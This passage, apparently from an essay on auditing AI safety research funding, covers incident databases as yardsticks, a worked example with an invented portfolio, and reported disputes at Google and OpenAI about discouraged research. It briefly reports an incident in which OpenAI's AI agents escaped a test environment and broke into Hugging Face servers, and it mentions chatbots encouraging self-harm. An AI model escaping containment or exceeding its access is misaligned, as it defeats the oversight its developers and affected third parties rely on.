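$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}.$$

The count of reported harms triples if use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and reporters notice twice as large a share of the harms. An auditor would see a growing problem even though each use had become safer.

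Entries also differ greatly in how many harms they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the number of harms described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the later entries covered whole populations of users. An auditor would therefore find a sixfold increase by counting entries and at least a five-thousandfold increase by counting harms.

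Incident databases depend on what journalists write about, and large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. A more serious problem for an audit is that the AI Incident Database probably leaves out harms that nobody has yet investigated or described well, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes. An audit based on the database would then miss the same harms that researchers have missed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking would rarely appear. An audit that relied only on incidents might therefore conclude that the ten conference papers Chalkidis and Søgaard found on such threats are enough.

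Some entries aren't harms. The OECD's monitor of incidents and "hazards" includes an open letter from AI company employees (OECD, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight*, 2024). An auditor has to remove such entries, or the yardstick will partly measure how many people are issuing warnings.

Better data may exist but be unavailable. The European Union requires providers of the riskiest systems to report serious incidents, and California requires the largest developers to report catastrophic ones, but neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An auditor should mark such topics "no yardstick", even though this makes the final table less satisfying.

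The remaining candidates are lists of topics, which can reveal topics with no grants but don't give expected shares. The MIT repository shows which risks people have written about, but a risk that appears in fifty frameworks may simply be fashionable. O'Brien and colleagues note that the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a 2025 overview, does not rank its research directions.

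How independent a benchmark is depends on who helped write it. Coefficient Giving's published calls for proposals list its priorities in detail, but comparing its grants with them only shows whether it did what it planned. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. Manifund's bulletin lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers. These backers did not necessarily write the fund's agenda, but an auditor of any of them would have to find out who did before using it as a benchmark.

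Yardsticks can also share contributors and categories. Peter Slattery, who led the repository, helped run the Delphi study and co-wrote the incident framework. The Delphi study used the repository's 24 groups, so both omit any risk those groups leave out. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between, say, the Delphi experts and a survey of people harmed by chatbots. Nobody seems to have used such a survey for this purpose.

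### An invented portfolio of 200 grants

Suppose a funder has made 200 grants in five areas, A to E. Under one yardstick, the areas should have 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 grants. Under a second, E should have only 1 percent of the portfolio, or two grants, and A to D should share the other 198 in the same proportions as under the first.

| Area | Grants made | Expected, first yardstick | Ratio | Expected, second yardstick | Ratio |
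|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 1.50 | 66 | 1.36 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 1.20 | 55 | 1.09 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 44 | 0.91 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 0.30 | 33 | 0.27 |
| E | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.50 |

By the first yardstick, E has a twentieth of what it should have. But the whole-portfolio measure $D$ is only 0.20, which means that 40 of the 200 grants would have to move.

Suppose the auditor merges D and E into one area. It has 10 grants where the yardstick implies 50, a ratio of 0.20. That still looks like a shortfall, but readers can't see that one half of the merged area has only a single grant. The overall measure doesn't change, because both areas were already short. Merging E with B is worse, because the combined area has 61 of an expected 70 grants, a ratio of 0.87, and the gap nearly disappears. The topic list therefore has to be final before anyone sees the counts.

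The second yardstick removes E's gap in another way. E's ratio of 0.50 means it has one grant instead of two, and by the Poisson test described earlier, an area that should have two grants will have one or none about 41 percent of the time. If E should have 20, chance would produce one or none about once in 23 million tries. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how many grants E should have. At the usual 5 percent level, one grant is surprisingly few only if E should have more than about 2.4 percent of the portfolio. The auditor can report that threshold for the funder and its critics to debate.

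D is the safer finding because it has well under a third of its expected grants on both measures, although its ratio on the first is much less extreme than E's.

The figure of one in 23 million assumes that the funder decides on each grant separately. If it sets up programmes of about ten related grants, the first yardstick implies two programmes for E, and the chance of having none is 14 percent. Measuring by money instead of number of grants can also change the result, because grant sizes vary widely. Coefficient Giving's range from $12,000 to $160 million. If E's only grant is for $20 million and the other 199 average half a million, E has 17 percent of the money, against the 10 percent that the first yardstick implies. An audit should report both the share of grants and the share of money, and check whether the $20 million funds one approach or many.

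### Projects that funders turned down

A funder's rejected applications could show whether anyone wanted to work on area E. In AI safety these records are incomplete, because many large funders don't rely on applications. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, the Astralis Foundation does not accept unsolicited ones, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety money. A researcher with an idea for E may therefore have had no funder to send it to.

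Where funders do take applications, the files could be very informative. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, made eight grants from more than 100 applicants in its first round, leaving more than 90 unsuccessful applications in one narrow field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers have acknowledged that in 2026 they did not go ahead with some applications their own evaluators had recommended. In October the Fund also withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. An auditor should list cases like the last two separately from proposals that evaluators thought were weak, because research quality may have had little to do with the decision. Application files may be lost when funders close, as the Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it would.

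Other public leads include the catalogue's "Graveyard" of research agendas known to be inactive and its list of organisations with no public output that year. The auditor could ask the people involved whether they finished, failed, ran out of money or lost interest. The protected survey designs described earlier would suit researchers who don't want a funder to identify them.

### What has come out about AI companies

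The documented cases of discouraged research in AI companies mostly concern publication. Reporters, employees and the companies often disagree about what happened.

The best-documented early example is Google's review of "sensitive topics", introduced in 2020 and described that December by the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, bias in Google's own services, or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A draft about recommendation systems had warned of "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results", but the published paper said such systems can promote accuracy and fairness.

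Google declined to comment on the report. That month, its senior vice president Jeff Dean had said the company was improving its review process and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The altered papers were published, so they aren't undone science. The requirement to consult three departments before starting is more relevant, because it might well have led researchers to pick easier subjects, but Dave and Dastin had no record of such choices.

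OpenAI has since faced similar complaints. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy (quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Four anonymous sources told WIRED that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, reportedly wrote to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

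OpenAI said that it had only widened the economic team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that he wasn't against discussing hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should also "build the solutions". OpenAI has since published on the subject. *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both "overstating immediate disruption" and understating the long-run effects, and OpenAI now supports outside economists through a research exchange. These publications are evidence against a general ban on the topic, but they can't show whether the studies that the four sources had in mind were ever finished.

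The most recent dispute concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

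OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

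The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which he describes as part of his job. Wang says the company cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked it to remove. Balesni believes the three put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests and lost their jobs for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty Democratic members of Congress have asked the company what the three shared and why it was grounds for dismissal.

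Neither account describes a study that someone stopped, so the link to undone science is indirect. In a joint letter, the three said that the way OpenAI carried out and explained the dismissals was making employees afraid to speak, and that the company might use the case to justify giving outside auditors less access. If they are right, some people will decide not to propose research, and only they will know about it.

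Reorganisations are equally hard to interpret. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. That August it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, but OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that other groups took over the team's duties. When a team closes, its projects may have ended or moved to other teams, so an auditor would need a list of the projects from before the closure and would have to trace each one.

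These reported cases don't measure how often companies drop projects. Reporters hear about disputes, so they rarely hear about researchers who quietly switched topics or laboratories where nobody interfered. Dividing the three altered papers at Google by the 200 that Dean mentioned wouldn't show how often papers are altered, because nobody checked the other 197. The cases are useful for deciding whom to survey and what to ask.

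### Getting past secrecy

Unpublished company research can make a topic look empty when it isn't. Companies could confidentially give the auditor a list of their internal safety projects, with each project's topic, start date and status (finished, active or stopped). The auditor would publish only the totals by topic. If companies had twelve unpublished projects in area E, that would be worth knowing even without the findings.

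Confidentiality agreements make it harder to ask employees about dropped studies. In a 2024 open letter, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They offered few details, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained, but one would expect that if the agreements worked. A company that agrees to an audit could give staff a written waiver allowing them to tell the auditor what a dropped study was about, when it stopped and why. The waiver would not need to cover results, code or model designs, so it would reveal few trade secrets. If the company refuses to give the waiver, the auditor should say so in the report.

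Some secrecy is justified, because publishing an easy way to make a model help with a biological weapon could do more harm than leaving a gap in the literature. The auditor only needs to know that the study exists. A reviewer with suitable security clearance could read the details and report whether the danger covers the whole topic or just part of it. Suppose a company has withheld four studies on biological weapons, and the reviewer finds that two contain dangerous instructions while the other two show that the company's safeguards fail. The second pair may need to stay private until the company repairs the safeguards, but after that the company's stated reason for withholding them no longer applies.

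### The funder's reply

Before publishing, the auditor should send the findings to the funder and give it a fixed time to answer. The funder should be able to correct facts and have its reply published unedited, but not to delay the report or change the audit's rules. Its answer will usually be one of the rival explanations for a gap, so it is useful to have in writing.

If the funder says that the auditor missed three grants in E, the count rises from one to four and the ratio from 0.05 to 0.20. The auditor should report both ratios, because the correction also shows that the public list was wrong. If the funder says that nobody applied, the auditor can check its files, but this reply explains very little if the funder doesn't accept applications. If the funder says that the proposals were poor, assessors who don't know which ones won funding can rate a sample.

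A funder may also say that someone else is covering the area. Suppose a second funder has made 200 grants, 15 of them in E. Together the two funders have 16 grants in E, compared with the 40 implied by the first yardstick, a ratio of 0.40. The gap is much smaller but hasn't closed. Or the funder may think that companies should pay for E. Saeri and colleagues' experts would partly agree, since they gave developers and governing bodies the main responsibility for dealing with AI risks. But this only explains the gap if companies are doing the research, so the auditor again has to consider the companies' unpublished projects.

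### Who could do the audit

The people best able to code the grants usually depend on the funders. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money, so almost any safety organisation that audited it would be judging a current or possible future source of income. Researchers who answer the survey are in the same position. Manifund's list is the most convenient overview of the field, but Manifund makes grants itself and handles some grants for another funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes advice from a panel of nine outside organisations but has named only four, so outsiders can't identify all the groups that have a say in its decisions.

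Some funders already have rules to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it gives away its shares in AI companies, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. These rules limit companies' influence on funders, but they don't limit the influence funders have on whoever audits them.

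METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders in and that the outsiders can then publish a detailed report. The fired researchers worried about future access, which is a reason to settle the terms of access in a contract before the work starts, including what happens if the company withdraws.

A university group that studies how science works, or a public audit office, would have less at stake in the audit than a safety organisation, but it would know less about AI and might confuse two approaches that sound alike. One solution is for the outside group to hold the data, choose the benchmarks and write the report, while safety researchers with different sources of income classify the grants without seeing the totals.

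Several funders could pay for the audit by putting the whole fee in a separate account before it begins, or a foundation with no AI grants could cover the fee. Saeri and colleagues' study offers one precedent, in which Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis or reporting. Even that would be too much involvement for an audit, because a funder that can adjust the topic list or the yardstick at the design stage can change the results without influencing the analysis. In the invented portfolio, moving E into B's row would be enough to change them.
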